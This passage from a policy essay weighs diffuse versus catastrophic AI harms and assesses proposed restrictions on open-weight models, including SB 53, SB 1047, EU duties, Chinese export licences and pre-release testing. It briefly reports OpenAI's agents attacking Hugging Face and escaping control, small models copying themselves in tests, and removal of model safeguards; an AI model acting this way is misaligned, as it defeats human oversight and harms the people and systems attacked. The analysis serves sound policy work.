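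An invented example shows what the single-incident rule leaves out. Suppose that in one year criminals use a model to commit a million frauds of $2,000 each, and that another group uses it for one cyberattack that costs $1.1 billion. The frauds cost:

1,000,000 × $2,000 = $2 billion

Together, the frauds do nearly twice as much damage as the attack, but only the attack exceeds a $1 billion threshold. Each fraud would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach it.

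The result depends on what counts as one incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Under that wording, a gang that caused $1.2 billion of damage by committing 600,000 of the frauds in one scheme would have reached the threshold. California prosecutors can already add up smaller thefts in the same way, combining thefts from several victims to pass the $950 line for grand theft if the thief acted on one plan, according to Plural (2022), which tracks legislation.

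The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further by making financial companies add together related computer incidents with the same root cause, as Gomez and colleagues point out. A similar rule for AI that treated the model as the root cause could combine frauds by criminals who have never met. The table applies each way of counting to a $1 billion threshold and ignores the laws' other conditions.

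| What the rule adds together | One attack costing $1.1 billion | A million frauds by one gang | A million frauds by unrelated criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one incident (SB 53 as signed) | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Damage from one incident, scheme or course of conduct (earlier draft) | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Damage from incidents with the same root cause (modelled on DORA) | Counts | Counts | Counts if the model is the root cause |

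Gomez and colleagues tried grouping incidents in this way when they tested their reporting procedure on ten cases. One was the wave of sexualised images that users made with Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. Each image scored as minor or moderate on its own, and the case qualified for international attention only when the researchers assessed the images together. Even then, the severity scale fitted poorly because it had no good measure for distress or loss of dignity.

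### The case for counting only catastrophes

Society can learn from small harms as they happen. After a thousand frauds, banks can change their rules before the next thousand. A catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the mistake, particularly if it kills very many people or puts an AI system beyond human control. This difference is much weaker for financial damage. NotPetya caused more than ten times the $1 billion threshold in damage, and the world economy absorbed it, so the threshold is a poor test of whether society can recover from a loss.

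Catastrophes are also hard to insure. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and that a company without enough money to pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it. He finds that market forces add to the pressure of lawsuits when risks are small or accidents involve a company's own products. This suggests that governments should concentrate on the disasters that markets and courts handle badly.

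However, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a well-designed legal requirement could create a specialised insurer for the largest developers, so catastrophes may be uninsurable only under present arrangements. Market pressure also works best when the people harmed are customers. Women in fake nudes and targets of scams usually have no contract with the model's developer, so they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

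Ordinary law is supposed to deal with the rest. Fraud, extortion and publishing intimate images without consent are crimes in many places, whichever tool the offender used. Courts punish the person who chose to do harm, which seems fairer than restricting everyone who uses the tool. But the police often cannot find scammers or reach them abroad, so a law against a harm is weak evidence that the harm is under control.

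The most persuasive reason not to count diffuse harm is that a low threshold for restriction would cover every useful technology. Criminals use telephones, email and bank transfers in frauds that cost billions of dollars a year. If total harm were enough to justify withholding a technology, governments would have to withhold all three. This is a good objection to using total harm alone, but a rule can count diffuse harm and weigh it against the benefits.

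### The case for counting diffuse harm

Someone who loses their savings to a thief is no better off if the thief robbed the other victims separately. Fifty-one people killed in separate incidents lose as much as 51 killed in one explosion, but only the explosion reaches the legal threshold.

Many small harms can also add up to more than a catastrophe, especially since catastrophes are uncertain. If the $1.1 billion attack in the example has a 10% chance of happening in any year, its expected cost is $110 million a year, while the frauds cost $2 billion a year. At the same 10% chance, the attack would have to cost $20 billion to match them.

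Small harms might also lead to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts sudden disasters with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this path to climate change, where each emission seems minor. In her scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment reinforce one another.

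Kasirzadeh makes a coherent case that this could happen, but a thought experiment cannot show how likely it is. Her scenario also includes terrorists who use AI to make pathogens, which the small-uplift assumption rules out. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, which is some evidence that AI has not yet done much to damage public debate. Damage to trust is therefore a reason to collect evidence but only a weak reason to withhold anything today.

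Evidence may be lacking partly because such harm is hard to see. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why people underestimate harms that build up through everyday use: no single dramatic event draws attention to them, other causes usually contribute, and researchers have to choose what to measure and for how long. Li and colleagues do not claim that these harms are as severe as a catastrophe, and they warn against assuming that repeated use of AI is harmful. They argue that low visibility should not lower a harm's priority, which is fair, but the harm's size still has to be estimated.

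### Whether small harms add up

Philosophers disagree about whether enough small harms can outweigh a grave one. Alastair Norcross has argued that they can, whatever the grave harm is. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that killing an innocent person is plausibly worse than giving any number of people a mild one-hour headache, and that Norcross's main argument depends on a false assumption.

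Many ethicists take a middle position called limited aggregation. In an example from *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024), they would save one person's life rather than save any number of people from losing a finger, but they would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm. On this view, harms add up only when they are close enough in seriousness to the harm they are weighed against. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls such harms "relevant", as *On Limited Aggregation* explains.

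Under limited aggregation, the harm to each victim matters more than the total. A $2,000 loss may be an annoyance to a rich person and a disaster for a poor one, so a million frauds would include both trivial and grave harms. A teenager left afraid for years by sexual imagery has plausibly suffered a harm closer to losing an arm than to having a headache. Someone who rejects Norcross's argument could therefore still add up much of the diffuse harm that AI does.

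None of these views supports the single-incident rule, because they concern how badly each person suffers, not whether everyone suffers in the same event. The $1.1 billion attack might cost 11 million bank customers $100 each, while every fraud victim in the example loses 20 times as much. A law with a financial threshold already adds up small losses, as long as a single event caused them. The better defence of the rule is practical, because investigators can usually agree that one large attack happened and what it cost, whereas nobody knows how many of a million frauds would have happened without AI.

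Uncertainty makes the comparison even harder. Suppose an attack has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people in a country of 10 million. Each resident then faces a one in a million risk of death each year, which many people would accept to avoid a one in 100 chance of having $2,000 stolen. Under limited aggregation, the catastrophe loses its special weight if we compare these risks, but not if we compare the deaths with the stolen money. People who accept limited aggregation can therefore disagree about open weights even if they agree on the facts.

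### Four comparison cases

Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, usually a few at a time. Governments license drivers, require seat belts and insurance, and punish dangerous driving. The total deaths justify these rules even though few crashes are catastrophes, but the benefits of cars are too large to justify a ban. Governments would therefore regulate cars badly if they considered only catastrophes or banned every technology whose total harm exceeded some limit.

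Encryption, which scrambles information so that only the intended person can read it, protects bank payments and private messages, but it also hides fraudsters and people who share images of child abuse. It is the closest of the four cases to open weights, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is published and criminals would ignore a ban. Its harms and benefits are both spread across many people, so a threshold for catastrophes doesn't help decide whether to restrict it. Counting only the harms would support a ban that made honest people less safe.

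Photo-editing software let people make fake nudes long before AI did. Most people use it for ordinary pictures, and making a convincing fake with it takes skill and time, which limits how many each abuser can make. Under either view, punishing abusers of this software is enough. An AI model that lets anyone make a hundred fakes in an hour is different because someone with the same intentions can harm far more people.

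Counting only catastrophes works worst for an image model that people use mainly for abuse. No single picture could reach a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the rule would leave the model unrestricted however many people it hurt. Yet a ban would prevent few legitimate uses. This makes Britain's ban on models adapted to make child sexual abuse material easy to defend.

The image model and the car both cause diffuse harm, but they differ in how much society would lose by banning them. Language models are much closer to cars in this respect, and general image models fall somewhere in between.

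### Large harms and narrow remedies

A larger harm deserves more effort, but its size does not show which remedy will work. Suppose that withholding the newest language models would prevent 2% of the example's $2 billion in annual fraud losses, saving $40 million a year, and that delaying first payments to strangers would prevent 20%, saving $400 million. If each rule cost $100 million a year, only the delay would be worthwhile.

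The threshold should also depend on what happens when an incident reaches it. Reporting an incident is a light burden, so a duty to report can apply to small harms. One of DORA's thresholds, for example, is a financial impact of only €100,000. A rule against publishing a model should need much stronger grounds. SB 53 uses its $1 billion threshold mainly to decide what developers must plan for and report, so lowering it, or counting related incidents together, would not by itself prevent any release.

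Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking ongoing harms the way banks track fraud, by comparing losses with a normal level and acting when they exceed a limit. Regulators would agree on categories of AI harm, then monitor them continuously and require a report only when the rate rose sharply or stayed high.

The researchers acknowledge that this proposal depends on data that mostly belongs to the companies running closed models. For open-weight models, the figures would have to come from banks, police, hosting sites and victim hotlines. Those sources measure actual harm, but they often cannot tell which model an offender used. Their figures could show that voice-cloning fraud had doubled in six months, but not that a particular release was responsible.

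### The balance without biology

An engineered pandemic would meet every condition of the argument for counting only catastrophes. It could kill millions of people, nobody could undo it, and no insurer or court could compensate for it. It would also be large enough to outweigh diffuse harm. Even the lower end of Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons was more than 100 times the AI-linked losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025.

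At a hundredth of that estimate, the two are about equal, though the comparison is rough. The small-uplift assumption therefore removes the main reason for thinking that catastrophes must outweigh everything else, as well as one danger from the list.

Cyberattacks and loss of control could still be catastrophic, but the evidence for either is less certain. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and could not tell whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. Most of the attacks recorded since then consist of many separate break-ins, each of which probably cost far less than $1 billion. Bengio and colleagues also judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes that judgement less reassuring, although OpenAI was still able to shut its agents down.

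The best-documented harms are spread across many people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made nonconsensual intimate images of them. Harm on this scale deserves government attention even though no single case comes near a legal threshold. But it mostly comes from image models, so it is a weak reason to withhold the most capable language models.

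## Which restrictions the remaining reasons support

Dangers other than biological misuse justify testing strong models and sometimes delaying their release. Most restrictions that governments have proposed are broader, so whether they are worthwhile depends on their drawbacks and how well officials could enforce them.

### What users would lose

Open-weight models are cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, about 57 times as much. The ratio exaggerates what a customer would lose, because Fable 5 is a stronger model and cheaper closed models exist. Coinbase's experience is a better guide. Brian Armstrong, the cryptocurrency exchange's chief executive, said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half by using GLM-5.2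 and Kimi models, while processing more tokens than before. If it had to switch back, its bill would roughly double.

Part of that extra cost would be someone else's income. In an invented example, a ban makes American companies pay $4 billion a year more for AI, and $2.5 billion of this becomes extra profit for developers of closed models. The country as a whole loses the remaining $1.5 billion, so the increase in customers' bills is larger than the cost to society. The extra profit also gives closed developers a reason to want the ban.

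Restrictions would also leave customers with fewer suppliers. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. OpenRouter's users can easily switch to the cheapest model, so the Chinese share is probably lower elsewhere. Developers built roughly 40% of the new modified models on Hugging Face from Alibaba's Qwen models.

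Relying on a few closed suppliers also means relying on their governments. After the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Chinese open-weight models do not remove this problem, because Beijing may restrict future releases. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version whatever either government does.

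Some work needs a model that runs on the user's own machines. According to its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models for classified or legally privileged material that cannot leave the building, and for work where a court or regulator may want a full record. It also uses them to test clients' security with permission, which closed models often refuse to help with.

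Nobody has measured what open weights add to the whole economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies and turned to research on open-source software, which by one estimate will add about 2.2% to world GDP in the long run. If open weights added a twentieth of that, losing them would cost about $110 billion a year in a $100 trillion world economy. The twentieth is a guess, and closed models could replace much of the lost value. Still, a complete ban could cost far more than a rule that holds back one or two models a year.

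### Whom a rule could stop

A government can restrict a model most easily before publication, when it has to deal with only one company. Afterwards, copies spread to public sites and file-sharing networks, and a company can run a copy in a data centre with no internet connection. According to Tom's Hardware, companies also modify these models and mix in their own data until it is hard to tell whether the result is still the original model.

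MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw copyright infringement and images of child abuse even though some people still obtain them. He expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same hidden markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies would not go. He is right that a law can be useful without stopping everyone. But ordinary companies are not the main danger, so a ban that stops only them does a lot of harm for little benefit.

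The share of the added harm that a rule prevents, e in the formula, depends on who does the harm. Suppose that casual offenders do 30% of it and organised groups with their own machines do the other 70%. If removing a model from the main hosting sites stops 80% of the casual harm and 10% of the organised harm, then:

e = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

If a foreign site keeps the files online and the rule stops only 40% of the casual harm, e falls to 0.19. Rules for hosting sites therefore work better against fake nudes, which many casual offenders make, than against espionage.

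### Whether restrictions push AI use out of sight

A restriction could also make people less safe by pushing them toward AI use with less oversight. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, predicts more unapproved use of AI, more reliance on foreign cloud companies, and a shift to suppliers outside Western rules wherever governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative.

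His evidence comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, which shows that buyers evade controls on chips. Weights are easier to copy than chips, so people would probably evade controls on weights too. This is a reason to expect a low e, but it does not show that a restriction would increase the harm.

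Gomes also cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey concerned employers' rules and did not measure whether employees had moved to riskier tools. His third piece of evidence is the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models, but that growth occurred without a general ban on open weights, so it cannot show what a ban would do.

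A restriction undermines safety only if the people it displaces do more extra harm than it prevents. Someone who runs downloaded weights offline is already unmonitored, so a ban can hardly make them harder to monitor. The argument that restrictions undermine safety works better for people who use open models through Amazon or Microsoft, which can close their accounts. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring such companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Criminals who rent from the large companies might move too, but nobody has measured how many would.

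Gomes accepts that licences and access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He proposes instead building checks into AI processors so that a machine could prove what it was running. These checks would mainly cover new chips, and older ones would keep working for years. His argument about fairness is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Organisations elsewhere can download a small model and run it on ordinary servers, so a ban on open-weight models would hurt countries that had no say in it.

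### The positions and the interests behind them

There are commercial interests on both sides of this debate. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) examines the companies that signed the July letter supporting open weights. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but it may worry that officials will decide which models any company can offer.

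The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes restrictions on principle. It thinks the loss of innovation and liberty from government limits is a greater danger than the models, and wants policy to treat open and closed models alike. It notes that open models had passed 90% of closed models' capabilities by January 2026. This strengthens the case that they are useful, but it also makes the loss of safeguards more serious, which Cato does not address. Cato also wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude instead of OpenAI's models, but this does not affect its main argument.

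David Sacks makes the opposite charge against the closed developers, saying that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. They would profit from a ban. But Amodei, writing for Anthropic, said the company had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and OpenAI signed the letter. However, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

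Sacks's charge is more plausible for testing rules, because a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models. Anthropic also endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, which would have burdened Anthropic itself, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. Critics have better grounds to suspect the White House, which kept its testing framework secret and largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

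Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI and use it for war and repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open. He proposes limiting chip sales to China and acting against distillation, both of which would also help Anthropic compete with its Chinese rivals. Those rivals gave up revenue by publishing weights but gained users and recognition around the world, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Since nearly everyone in the debate stands to gain from the position they defend, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

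### A ban above a computing threshold

Gladstone AI's 2024 proposal to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models cited cyberattacks and loss of control as well as biological misuse. Neither of the other two risks was enough to justify a ban at the time, so a ban based on them would have rested on forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated vulnerability searches to be low, and the best models of early 2023 had failed almost all of AISI's replication tests.

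By late 2026 the premises about ability and intent hold for routine cyberattacks, but the ban would be ineffective. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover none of the Chinese models released by October. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the largest of them, but American law does not bind their developers. Both thresholds would miss the small models that copy themselves in tests and the image models that people use to make fake nudes. Attackers would lose little if American developers stopped publishing strong models and Chinese developers did not.

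The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the American rule that came closest to a ban, also gives no support for one. It did not restrict published weights, even though biological weapons were among its stated grounds, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Commerce Department formally removed the rule from its regulations in November 2026 and said that nobody had ever enforced it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

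The risk of losing control of AI could justify a ban on releasing the weights of models that greatly speed up AI research. Testing for that ability would identify these models better than counting the operations used in training.

### California's SB 1047

Removing biology from SB 1047 would have left most of the bill intact, including its provisions on cyberattacks and on models acting with little oversight. Those risks alone made it reasonable in 2024 to require developers to write a safety plan. The requirement applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, for which a plan is a small expense, and the plans could have supplied some of the evidence that NTIA had just found missing.

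The rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was harder to justify. Based on evidence from 2024, it probably would not have stopped any releases on non-biological grounds. It would still have burdened developers, because they could not know how far courts would hold them responsible for copies that others modified cheaply.

That objection is weaker now. OpenAI has shown that a developer can modify a copy of its model as a skilled attacker would and test it before release, so a law could require this and protect developers who do it properly. But SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight models at hacking in July 2026. The release rule was therefore doubtful in 2024 and is still doubtful in 2026. SB 53 dropped that rule and kept the published plans, which were the better-supported part of SB 1047.

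### The European Union's duties

Most of the risks in the EU's Code of Practice are not biological, so the duties for models with systemic risk are still justified when biological misuse is set aside. They are also easier to justify because they require tests and reports but do not ban publication. When the duties took effect in August 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking, which was reason enough to start testing them. The case for the duties is stronger in late 2026, after the attacks with Chinese models and the escape of OpenAI's agents.

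The EU threshold of 10^25 operations covers the largest Chinese training runs, but California's does not. A developer cannot monitor copies that other people run, and Özcan and colleagues note that the code instead encourages safeguards and documentation before release. Gomes points out that someone who strips out a model's refusals uses too little computing power for the Act to treat them as a new provider with duties of their own. The original developer's tests therefore have to cover what a model can do without safeguards. The EU also has little power over a foreign developer that publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe.

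These duties do almost nothing about small self-copying models, fake nudes or ordinary fraud. The EU's separate ban on AI systems that generate fake nudes is a better way to prevent them.

### An American ban on using Chinese models

The American plans to restrict Chinese open models had little to do with biology, so assuming that open models give little help with biological misuse hardly changes the case for those plans. Amodei's objection is decisive for cyberattacks and fraud, because foreign spies and criminals would still have the weights if American companies were banned from using them. The ban would also deprive American companies of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

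The ban would have failed the test in 2025 and still fails it. It would have most of the drawbacks of a restriction, including higher prices and the loss of models that researchers can modify. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

Officials could get a similar result without a formal ban. Tom's Hardware reports that government sources told Axios that procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure might persuade American companies to drop the models. Informal pressure would be worse than a ban in one respect, because companies would have no written rule to challenge.

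The worry about hidden backdoors supports a narrower restriction. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in October 2026, that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that depends on them. A government can reasonably be stricter about its own computers than about everyone else's, even without proof of a backdoor. But the bill would do nothing about the harms open-weight models pose to the public.

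### China's licences

China's draft lists pathogen research separately, so its AI controls do not depend on biology. Unlike an American ban, they would bind the developers of the strongest open-weight models. The strongest case is for the prohibition on exporting tools that write malicious code and evade defences. Such tools have few uses for ordinary customers, and the draft had already led Tencent and Moonshot to reduce their models' cyber abilities. The prohibition's main weakness is that it would not stop transfers within China, so a group such as Vapor Panda might still get the tools from a Chinese developer.

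The licence for frontier weights is less well targeted. It applies to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, whether or not they are dangerous, and large models are the hardest to use for secret replication. It would soon affect many more releases, because Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that the draft exempts weights that are already public, which gives developers an incentive to publish before the rule takes effect. A model published in a hurry may get less testing.

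Foreign companies would bear much of the burden. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses building on Chinese models could face uncertainty over future releases. Automatic licensing may keep this burden low, but it also makes the licence a weak safeguard. The ministry could reduce the burden and strengthen the safeguard by replacing the size condition with a test of cyber abilities and a short delay for models that do very well on it.

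### Mandatory testing before release

Amodei's proposal covers cyber risks and misalignment as well as biology, so two of its three grounds remain. Testing has an advantage over a ban because it identifies the dangerous models before anyone pays to delay them. In an invented example, developers release 50 strong models in a year, and delaying one of them by three months would prevent $300 million of damage from attacks. Each test costs $2 million and each delay $20 million.

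- Delaying all 50 models costs 50 × $20 million = $1 billion.
- Testing all 50 and delaying one costs 50 × $2 million + $20 million = $120 million.

Both rules prevent the same damage, but only testing is worth its cost. Even if the tests had only a 50% chance of detecting the dangerous model, the expected benefit would fall to $150 million, which is still more than the cost.

American officials told the leading companies on August 4 that the government's voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. His argument is a good reason not to write the tests into law, but an agency could update them. It is not a reason to exempt open models, which need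 testing more because nobody can withdraw them.

Three American proposals would go further:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. MeriTalk reports that the review would cover cyber threats as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Deployment would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations.
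- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its Democratic co-author was rewriting it after her party won both houses of Congress in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
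- Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge block a model at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control, and exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

None of these proposals depends on biology alone. The American AI Security Act comes closest to what the cyber evidence supports, but a review limited to those threats would miss loss of control. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Revenue is a bad measure for companies that give their models away, so an open-weight developer could escape the rules unless its research spending exceeded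 the threshold.

Testing also has to reach foreign models. MacCarthy would require every model sold in the United States to meet the same safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. But a rule about sales cannot stop a company from posting weights on a foreign site. Until China takes part, American tests could delay only a few of the strongest open-weight releases, though defenders could use the results to see what to prepare for.

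The table gives a judgement on each restriction as of early December 2026. It has no column for removable safeguards because the ability to remove safeguards increases the harm from every kind of misuse. The mark for testing under replication assumes that the tests include small models.

| Restriction | Cyberattacks | Autonomous replication | Loss of control | Nonconsensual sexual imagery | Fraud |
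|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weights above a computing threshold | Unsupported | Unsupported | Doubtful | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| SB 1047's duties, including its release rule | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Supported | Doubtful | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| US ban on using Chinese open models | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
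| China's ban on exporting AI attack tools | Supported | Doubtful | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| China's licence for frontier weights | Doubtful | Unsupported | Doubtful | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Mandatory testing before release | Supported | Supported | Supported | Doubtful | Unsupported |
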